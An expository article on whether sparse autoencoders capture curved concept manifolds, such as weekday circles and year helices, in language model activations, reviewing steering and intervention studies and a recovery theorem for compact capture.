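# Sparse autoencoders and concept manifolds in language model activations

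## What a sparse autoencoder assumes and what a concept manifold is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the activations of a larger network as sums of a few fixed directions, chosen from many thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained models into parts a person can understand, use it to list the concepts that a language model represents. The method assumes that every concept has its own direction. Some concepts do not seem to fit this assumption. The days of the week, for example, appear to lie on a circle, which no single direction can describe. Researchers call a curved, low-dimensional structure of this kind a concept manifold.

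### Activations, superposition and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, it is a list of 4,096 numbers.

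Individual activations inside a network are rarely interpretable on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, interference in toy models stays rare and small as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A nonlinear read-out can then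 suppress the interference, but it also shrinks the values it keeps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated superposition in simple networks but left open how much of this carries over to real ones.

The linear representation hypothesis treats each concept as a fixed direction $w_i$ in activation space, rather than as a single neuron, and scales it by a coefficient $a_i$ for how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$ in which most coefficients are zero. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) observe that the hypothesis has historically combined two claims. They dispute the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, but not the claim that the model's state is a sparse sum of representations.

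### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and the coefficients from the activations alone. Write the activation as a row vector $x$ of length $d$. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, and with the bias terms left out, the network computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD = \sum_i z_i D_i .$$

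The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $W$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. What remains is the code $z$, a list of non-negative coefficients. The decoder then adds up the rows $D_i$ of a second learned matrix, each weighted by its coefficient. These rows are the atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. An atom together with the pattern of inputs on which its coefficient is non-zero is a feature. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise

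$$\lVert x - zD \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and $R(z)$ penalises codes with many or large entries. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Every atom has length one. Without that constraint, training could lower a penalty on the size of the coefficients by shrinking them and lengthening the atoms to match, and the code would be no sparser than before.

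An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, whereas a sparse one usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions but can use only a few of them at a time. The reason, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is that a collection of texts may span a great many concepts while a single text contains very few. A typical dictionary from Bhalla and colleagues has 32,768 atoms for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations and allows 64 non-zero coefficients per token, about 0.2 per cent of the total.

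The five variants that they trained differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1, the "standard" variant, adds to the loss $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, so that each coefficient raises the loss in proportion to its size.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of activations at once, so that $k$ is only an average and one token may use more atoms than another.
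- JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold and sets to zero any coefficient below it, leaving larger ones unchanged.
- Matryoshka arranges the atoms in nested groups and trains the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, which favours general concepts in the first group.

All five share the same decoder, which restricts each atom in two ways. An atom is one-dimensional, so its coefficient can move the reconstruction only along one line. Because coefficients are never negative, it can move the reconstruction in only one direction along that line. A quantity that can be positive or negative therefore needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions.

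### Weekdays and years

The days of the week show the problem with using one direction per concept. A circle places each day next to the days before and after it. A single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Seven perpendicular directions of equal length would put every day equally far from every other, so the distances would not express the order of the days.

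Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two sets of prompts, 420 that give a time on some day of the week and 199 that give a year, and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each prompt. They then applied principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. They describe the weekdays as forming a circle, which Engels and colleagues had earlier found in two other models, and the years as forming a helix. A helix repeats while advancing steadily, which would suit years, because their last digit recurs every ten years while the count keeps rising. The shape may depend on the model, since Engels and colleagues show the years of the twentieth century on a circle in GPT-2, a much smaller model.

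The concept manifold, in these cases, is the set of all contributions that "day of the week" or "year" makes to the activation as its value varies. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it empirically to mean a low-dimensional curved structure on which the representations appear to lie, and they adopt the stricter mathematical definition only as a working assumption. Their examples include colours on a paraboloid, with hue running around it; temperatures and ages along lines; and places in a hierarchical tree. A tree does not meet the mathematical definition at the points where it branches.

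### Two kinds of dimension

A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number, the angle, is enough to specify any point on it. The smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2.

| Shape | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | $a$, with $a \ge 0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 |
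| Helix | $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta,\ \alpha\theta)$ | 1 | 3 |
| Clifford torus | $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)$ | 2 | 4 |

The helix still has a single intrinsic coordinate, a point's position along the curve, but the climb $\alpha\theta$ takes it out of the plane. The familiar torus, the surface of a doughnut, fits in three dimensions. Two separate cyclic quantities, such as the hour of the day and the month of the year, also trace out a torus when each has a circle in its own plane, but this one, the Clifford torus, fills four dimensions. Embedding dimension therefore depends on how a shape sits in space as well as on the shape. Bhalla and colleagues assign their torus four dimensions, although the formula printed beside it begins and ends like the doughnut's. Confusingly, they usually call the embedding dimension "ambient", but their formal definition of the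 model uses that word for the intrinsic dimension.

If the two angles of a Clifford torus vary independently, the torus can be described as two circles added together with nothing lost, so it is unclear whether it should count as one concept. Engels and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. An ideal weekday circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates satisfy $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no rotation removes this dependence.

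In a real model, the embedding dimension may be larger than a plot suggests. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Chris Olah notes that nearby points on a manifold are nearly parallel as vectors, and that a model may need to distinguish them more sharply than a simple shape allows. He suspects the model could do this by bending the curve into more dimensions, so what looks like noise around a clean circle might be part of the geometry. His evidence is limited to preliminary toy experiments.

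### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

The linear picture needs only a small change to make room for such shapes. Bhalla and colleagues call the result an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \quad |S| \ll m .$$

There are $m$ manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_m$, one per concept, and each input involves only a small set $S$ of them. Each active manifold contributes one point $m_i$, which the map $f_i$ places in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the resulting vectors. For a sentence about a Tuesday in 1987, the sum would contain one point from the weekday circle, one from the helix of years, and one from each of the other active concepts. When every manifold is a ray, each term is a fixed direction times a coefficient, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition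 arises when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than $d$.

Engels and colleagues had already proposed a similar model, a multi-dimensional version of the superposition hypothesis in which the activation is a sum of many sparse, irreducible features, each in a low-dimensional subspace almost perpendicular to the others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start from nearly the same sum but assume that the subspaces are exactly perpendicular, which they say is for convenience. None of this work establishes that language models are built this way. Bhalla and colleagues say that they do not claim this, and that they chose the model because it allows exact definitions.

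A feature with several dimensions can still be linear. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday circle as linear in that it lies within a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. In the Anthropic note, Olah argues that the older formulation conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly. By linear behaviour he means that features combine by addition and that a stronger instance of a feature is a longer copy of the same vector. He considers linear behaviour much the deeper idea. A circle is compatible with it, within limits. If the weekday signal can vary in strength, each day becomes a ray from the origin, the circle thickens into a disc or ring, and changing the day changes the angle.

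On this view, one can still look for a single direction to detect Tuesdays, because Tuesday is one of the rays. But there is a ray for every angle, and Tuesday's has no special status. If the representation is continuous, there is also a ray for midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Spanning or covering piece by piece

Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility of such structures in 2023, in one of the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular. They had expected discrete one-dimensional features whose directions were spread out roughly evenly, but the directions came in clusters, and larger dictionaries kept splitting old features into finer ones. With 512 atoms they found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits; with 4,096 atoms there were three, and with 16,384 many more. They speculated about higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", some of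 which would have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and wondered whether this explained the continued splitting.

A dictionary of one-dimensional atoms can represent a circle in two different ways. Suppose the days of the week lie in order at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, centred at (1, 1) in some plane, with Monday at (2, 1). Two atoms along the axes of the plane are enough to represent every day. Tuesday has the coefficients 1.62 and 1.78, Thursday has 0.10 and 1.43, and both atoms are active on all seven days. The centre has to be away from the origin because coefficients cannot be negative. In this case a small, fixed set of atoms spans the manifold, which is the intuition behind the formal definition of capture. Alternatively, the dictionary can hold seven atoms, one pointing at each day, and use one at a time. Each atom then covers a piece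 of the circle, and adding more atoms could make the pieces smaller.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the seven days exactly. Bhalla and colleagues stress that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry in some form, and that the open question is how the geometry is organised. In the two-atom dictionary, the first coefficient is 1.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't identify either day without the second coefficient. In the seven-atom dictionary, each atom looks like a detector for one day, and you can't tell from the Tuesday atom alone that the days form a circle.

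## Whether weekdays, months and years form continuous curves

A dictionary with one atom for each day of the week does not show the order of the days, and it may also miss information that lies between them. A language model might place Tuesday evening slightly further round the circle than Tuesday morning, and seven separate atoms would describe those intermediate positions badly. Alternatively, the model might use only seven points in calendar order, and the rest of a curve drawn through them would not correspond to anything the model represents. Most of the evidence concerns the weekdays, which here include Saturday and Sunday.

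### Irreducible features and their two indices

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts. If $f$ stands for the feature's values, and $a$ and $b$ for the two groups of coordinates after the split, their distribution must take one of these forms:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{(separable)}$$

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \quad 0 < w < 1 \qquad \text{(a mixture)}$$

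In a separable feature, knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$; the latitude and longitude of places might be an example. In a mixture, a share $w$ of the points has $b$ exactly equal to zero, expressed by $\delta(b)$, and the rest lie elsewhere. Dog breed is an example if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is in use at a time.

Real activations are scattered, so neither equation holds exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is

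$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $a$ reveals about $b$, and the minimum runs over all rotations. For a two-dimensional cloud they try 1,000 angles. A low value means that some rotation nearly separates the coordinates. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right).$$

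In two dimensions, each choice of $v$ and $c$ defines a line. The index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around any such line. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of all the points from the line, and Engels and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.1$. A high index means that many points lie close to one line, as they would in a mixture.

Engels and colleagues applied the separability and mixture indices to GPT-2, after sorting the atoms of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters of similar direction and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time. In the weekday cluster, the first principal component measures how strongly the feature is present, so the circle appears in the second and third components. On that plane, the weekdays have a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than typical clusters. When the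 researchers ranked the clusters by a combination of the two indices, the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the indices moved the months down to 105th.

These ranks do not show that the weekdays form a ring. Seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon are not separable, because independent coordinates would arrange the points in a complete rectangular grid, and seven is prime, so the only possible grid is a single row. But the points are a mixture under the strict formula. A line through any two corners holds 2/7 of the probability and the other five corners lie off it, so $w = 2/7$. A continuous ring is not a mixture under this formula, since a line crosses it in at most two places and those hold no probability. The verbal version of the condition, that the parts never occur together, is more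 demanding than the formula. The heptagon does not meet it, because two perpendicular lines can pass through at most four of its corners.

The softened index removes most of this difference. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best band on the heptagon contains two of the seven points, which gives an index of 0.29. On an evenly filled ring, the best band runs along the edge of the circle and contains about 0.22 of the points. The weekdays can therefore count as irreducible under this index, but a good score is hardly any evidence that the arcs between them are filled. Engels and colleagues note that their definition does not require continuity, and that the days and months they found sit at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon with nothing in between.

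### Replacing the day on the circle

A circle in a plot of a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does. To test this, Engels and colleagues used questions that amount to addition on a cycle, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday questions, which combined seven days with offsets of one to seven, and 144 month questions. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too.

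In the two larger models, they then changed the day partway through the computation. They took the activations at the day's token, reduced them to their top five principal components and fitted a linear map, or probe, from these to a unit circle with the days at equal angles. To turn a Monday into a Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point on the circle into the activation. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, because the model might otherwise recover the original day from information stored elsewhere. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and compared them with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day or month.

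In the early layers, the circle alone had almost the same effect as the whole activation. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The plane spanned by the autoencoder's weekday atoms worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's logit (the model's score for a token before it computes probabilities) from the original answer's. A negative difference means that the model now preferred the new answer. The difference averaged −2.58 with the probe and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane. When they applied both at layer 6 without refitting, the probe no longer had an effect (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still did (−2.32).

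These experiments are good evidence that the models use this plane to determine the day, but they provide less evidence about the arcs. Engels and colleagues wrote points from all over the disc into layer 5 of Mistral and found that the answer depended on the angle. But they recorded only which weekday had the highest logit, which has to jump from one day to the next whether or not the representation is continuous.

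They tested continuity directly with the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the equivalent phrases for the other days. At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late version lay closer to the next. They concluded that the model can map intermediate times to their expected places on the circle.

### Steering along a fitted curve

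Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) constructed the curve explicitly and moved activations along it in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B similar addition questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all the questions with the same answer, giving one centroid per day, month, letter or age. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the centroids in their natural order.

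They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the model's probability distributions over the relevant words, with one extra entry for everything else. When the model's answer is Friday, for example, most of the probability falls on Friday and some of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. They took square roots so that ordinary distance would be a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ, then fitted a spline through these averages too.

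Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line, and recorded the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any weekday. They added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve over the whole path and called this total the energy. A lower energy means more natural outputs.

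| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations involve no steering and compare distances between pairs of centroids with distances between the matching outputs, measured along the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

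At layer 28, the arc is a much better path between two days than the chord. This does not settle whether the model ever uses the arc, because a spline will pass through any seven points in any order a researcher chooses. The output curve is also interpolated between days, so low energy there means that the outputs stay close to what a smooth transition would look like, which may differ from anything the model produces unprompted.

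### Spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the assumption that points all along such a curve correspond to meaningful values. They fitted the weekday curve in the same way but intervened much earlier, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, on the weekday token of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation round the curve in equal steps and measured the effect on the model's output and the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

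Steps along the curve had little effect near each weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the result looked like a staircase. Gupta and colleagues then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the layer 28 activation responds to each number at layer 2, and used its overall size to measure sensitivity. Sensitivity had seven minima round the ring, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, so the pattern does not depend on the exact path of the spline.

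The strength of the effect depends on how it is measured. Llama-3.1-8B was 3.71 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between the days as at them. The ratio was 6.68 for Mistral 7B and 1.34 for GPT-2 XL. When movement in all directions is included, the ratios drop to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL has almost no spokes by this measure. Gupta and colleagues interpret the points of lowest sensitivity as states that the model really uses, because earlier studies found that ordinary activations tend to lie on plateaus where small changes have little effect. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks such states.

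The seven weekday names in the vocabulary explain part of the sevenfold pattern, but not all of it. The model's scores for those names change a great deal during steering, even in sentences where a weekday is an unlikely next word. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output, the signal shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the pattern too. The tokens that followed it most closely had nothing to do with weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random words' vectors were.

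If the arcs do represent something, some input should produce activations on them, and time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and read the activation at the weekday token. Clock time had its own direction, at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8 per cent of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside that plane. Within the plane, early times did shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had observed, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, so a ring that represented the passage of time would need far larger shifts. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation by about as much as clock times did.

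The model also made no visible use of the small shift. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the off-ring part of the early–late difference made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the strongest evidence against reading the ring as continuous time, because it shows that the model represents the time of day off the ring and uses that representation in its predictions.

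Uncertainty might also produce activations between the days. If a model is unsure whether the day is Monday or Wednesday, its activation might lie on the arc between them. Gupta and colleagues tested this kind of uncertainty with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference became more even, the activation at the full stop moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the sentence was definite about one day, while its angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days because their clusters are too close together to separate cleanly.

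Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything else that might fill the gaps, using 32,799 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps initially looked full. To find the source of the scatter, they replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together, and once they subtracted this common shift, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. However, because every excerpt ends in a day's name, the test can only detect contexts that move a named day round the ring. It does not cover passages that refer to a time between two days without ending in a day's name.

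### Early and late layers

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth transitions and Gupta and colleagues found a staircase in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference must come from where they intervened. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, close enough to the end that a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the logits. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gives a blend of the two answers. Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, after which many layers can still amplify or suppress the difference. They found that the contrast between the days and the arcs grows steadily from layer to layer.

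The two studies also changed activations at different positions in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the last token, just before the model answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues changed it at the day mentioned in the sentence. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the arithmetic questions, they found steps at the mentioned day in layer 2 and a smooth response at the answer position in layer 28. The two results are therefore compatible, but a smooth response just before the output is weak evidence about how the model represents a day it has read.

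*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and later converts 14 to February. This is puzzling if the model stores the months on a circle, because one would expect it to rotate six steps instead. The same distinction between positions helps with this puzzle.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition by swapping parts of the activation between prompts. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, at the last token, they could swap the starting month or the number of months and get the matching answer in more than 95 per cent of cases. After that block, such swaps mostly failed, and the model had combined the month and the number into a result. They then copied this result from a month question into a plain addition problem. In over 60 per cent of cases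 the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months or days at the token that names the month or day, in all the layers they examined. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This does not contradict the finding of Engels and colleagues, since a model can read a day from a circle and do the addition elsewhere. It also means that the layer 28 curve represents the finished answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, and they left open how the model turns the sum into a month.

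### Why the points lie in a circle at all

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often words occur together, which could explain why it forms even if the model does not need it for arithmetic. In ordinary text, the rate at which two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, appear near each other at roughly the same rate as July and August.

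They worked out the consequences for word embedding models, simple models that learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. Arrange the co-occurrence statistics of the twelve months in a table. If each entry depends only on the interval between two months, every row is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. For a month at position $x$, with the year running from −1 to 1, the learned vector is proportional to

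$$(a_1\cos\pi x,\; a_1\sin\pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\; \dots), \qquad a_n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how slowly co-occurrence falls off with distance. The first pair of coordinates has the largest amplitude and traces a circle. The later pairs add smaller ripples, which bend the circle into further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, and for them the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

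At moderate embedding dimension, the circle remains even when they delete every sentence that contains two months. They explain that the use of many other words also varies with the time of year, so the order of the months can still be recovered from the words that appear near each one. The derivation doesn't require any input between March and April. Twelve words with the right statistics are enough to produce twelve points on a circle, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern for the seven days.

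In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that the model maps these values to directions continuously, with different values going to different directions. A concept whose values lie on a circle then produces a loop, one whose values lie in an interval produces a curve, and one with $m$ separate values produces $m$ separate points. On this account, whether the weekdays form a curve depends on whether the model treats "day of the week" as seven separate values or as a position in a continuous week. The geometry of the seven named days is not enough to tell which of these the model does.

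### Beyond the weekdays

The evidence for discrete states comes only from experiments with weekdays, which Gupta and colleagues note may be especially likely to look discrete because there are just seven of them. If weekday states are discrete, an atom that responds to Tuesday may correspond to a real state of the model rather than an arbitrary slice of a ring. Months, which have twelve names and form the same kind of circle, are an obvious next case, but nobody has reported the same tests for them. Unlike a weekday, a month contains numbered dates. Modell and colleagues passed dates from "1st January" to "31st December" through an OpenAI text-embedding model and obtained a rough loop, so in that model at least, ordinary inputs fall between the middle of one month and the middle of the next.

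Years are harder to classify. Modell and colleagues measured each year's position along the curve in GPT-2's activations for the twentieth century, and the order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.97 (Kendall) and over 0.99 (Spearman). The years could still be a hundred separate states, but with so many neighbours so close together, the difference from a continuous curve may matter much less than it does with seven weekdays. Ages resemble years in this respect. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues report for ages come from layer 28, so they are open to the same doubt as those for weekdays.

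Hue and temperature vary continuously in the world, which makes a continuous representation more plausible. Modell and colleagues, again using the text-embedding model, found that English colour names form a loop in the order of the colour wheel. Bhalla and colleagues describe temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B as lying along a line. Neither result shows that a point between two named colours or two written temperatures has a meaning in the model. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work.

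The clearest example of a filled curve comes from a network trained on video, not language. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car in a valley, where the car's position can take any value in a range. The network's activations lay along a curve ordered by position. When they steered the activations along this curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, but steering in a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination.

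## What a small set of atoms must do to capture a manifold

In the weekday example, the two-atom dictionary uses the same atoms all week and the seven-atom dictionary does not. Bhalla and colleagues base their definition of capture on this difference. Take a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ with embedding dimension $k$, and write $z_i(x)$ for the coefficient that the encoder gives atom $D_i$ at the point $x$. The autoencoder captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a single group $S^\star$ of at most $k$ atoms for which

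$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^\star} z_i(x)\, D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Bhalla and colleagues call this subspace capture or compact capture. For a ray, $k = 1$ and the definition describes an ordinary feature, where one atom represents one concept.

### One group for every point

The same group of atoms has to reconstruct every point on the manifold. If each point could have its own group, almost any sparse autoencoder would meet the requirement, since it uses few atoms on any one input. The seven-atom dictionary needs only one atom to reconstruct Tuesday, but any two of its atoms fail to reconstruct the other five days of the week. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also has to be small compared with the size of the manifold. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an empty group captures a circle of radius 1 around the origin, because its output is the zero vector,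 which is at distance 1 from every point on the circle.

The coefficients in the definition are the ones the encoder produces, so a dictionary can contain suitable atoms and still not capture the manifold. For example, suppose 20 atoms lie at intervals of 18 degrees in the plane of a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the encoder gives each atom $u_j$ the coefficient $\tfrac15\max(0,\, x\cdot u_j)$, which a ReLU encoder can compute in one step. The atoms form ten opposite pairs, each pair contributes $\tfrac15 (x\cdot u)\,u$, and the ten contributions sum to $x$. But nine or ten atoms are active at every point and none has a coefficient above 0.2, so reconstructing the point from any two of them leaves an error of at least 0.6. The atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees could reconstruct the circle if the encoder made their coefficients five times larger and switched off the other 16.

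### Shattering and dilution

When no small group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold, different atoms cover different regions of it. This is called tiling, and the region where an atom is active is its receptive field. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an example from the temperature line in Llama-3.1-8B in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its plain-language account of the study. An atom with a label about cold weather is active at one end of the line, and an atom with a label about extreme heat is active at the other.

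Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the receptive fields barely overlap, so only one or very few atoms are active at each point, and moving along the manifold switches from one atom to the next. They compare this to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In dilution, several atoms are active at each point and partly duplicate one another, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The 20-atom code is an example of dilution.

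| Regime | Atoms used over the whole manifold | Atoms active at one point | Do pairs of atoms fire together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | Nearly all of the group | Yes |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or very few | Hardly ever |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$, often ten times as many | Several | Only if their regions overlap |

The number of atoms in a tiling depends on how much of the manifold each atom covers, not on the embedding dimension, so a circle could have seven or seventy tiles. Bhalla and colleagues use the terms somewhat loosely. They sometimes use "tiling" to mean only shattering, and they also describe dilution as a mixture of capture and tiling.

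### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an autoencoder must capture a manifold. The theorem has three premises:

- The dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span the manifold's subspace, once its offset from the origin has been subtracted.
- The coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, is below $1/(2k-1)$.
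- The reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$ at every point of the manifold.

The autoencoder then captures the manifold at precision $O(\lambda)$, meaning the error from using only those $k$ atoms is at most a constant times $\lambda$. The constant depends on $k$ and $\mu$.

| Shape | $k$ | Coherence must be below | Angle between any two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1/3 | 70.5° to 109.5° |
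| Helix | 3 | 1/5 | 78.5° to 101.5° |
| Clifford torus | 4 | 1/7 | 81.8° to 98.2° |

Unrelated directions easily meet these bounds. The most similar pair among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

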